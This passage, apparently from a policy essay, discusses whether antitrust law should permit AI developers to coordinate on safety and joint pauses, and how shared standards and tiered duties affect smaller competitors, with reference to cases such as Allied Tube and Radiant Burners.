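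*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the bill would keep competition law from deterring legitimate cooperation. A press release from Senator Banks's office (2026) also quotes Schnabel as a supporter of the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers filed their lawsuit in September.

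The companies' own request met more resistance. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, the administration described the request as "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

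When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition experts about a joint slowdown, most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies could help. One pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that the agencies lack the authority and expertise to weigh safety against competition. The agencies can already review a specific plan in advance and tell the companies whether they intend to challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves developers more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

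Advance review seems sufficient for incident reports and common tests, where the legal risk is already low. It is less useful for a pause, because an agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop private plaintiffs. Developers that want legal protection for a joint pause need a law that permits it or a government that orders it. Either would also let public officials, rather than the firms, decide how long the pause should last.

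### Do shared rules keep newcomers out?

Ferguson suspects that large AI companies want rules that newcomers can't afford. Many safety costs are about the same for every firm. If tests and audits cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg report evidence of a similar effect. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% in the short run, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

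If only the leading developers paused, smaller rivals could catch up, so a pause protects incumbents only if it also binds those rivals. That is why Ferguson objected to combining an exemption with new regulations.

Tiered duties can spare small firms much of the cost. California's main requirements exempt developers below a revenue threshold, and the safety chapter of the EU code is meant for developers of the most capable models. Small companies such as the French start-up Pleias were among the code's first signatories, so a shared text doesn't have to exclude them.

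However, revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company can build a powerful model, especially if it can copy some of a larger rival's work through distillation. Basing duties on a model's capabilities would cover such companies but would again raise costs for small developers. An industry body could reduce those costs by charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting small developers use its testing facilities. Felstead similarly suggests that sharing computing power for safety work could help smaller developers.

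Open membership helps but is not enough. In *Allied Tube*, open membership let the steel companies pack the meeting. A standards body also needs voting rules that stop any one group from controlling the result, and small developers need the time and money to take part. In Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, open membership also removes the founders' reason to start a club, but admitting only firms that meet the standard would preserve some of the label's value.

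These safeguards matter most if customers start to insist on a certificate. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that the American Gas Association had refused its heater a safety seal after unfair tests that its competitors had influenced. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for the heater, so nobody could use it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An AI standards body could reduce the risk of a similar dispute by publishing its tests, keeping competitors out of decisions on individual models and letting a rejected developer appeal to an independent panel.
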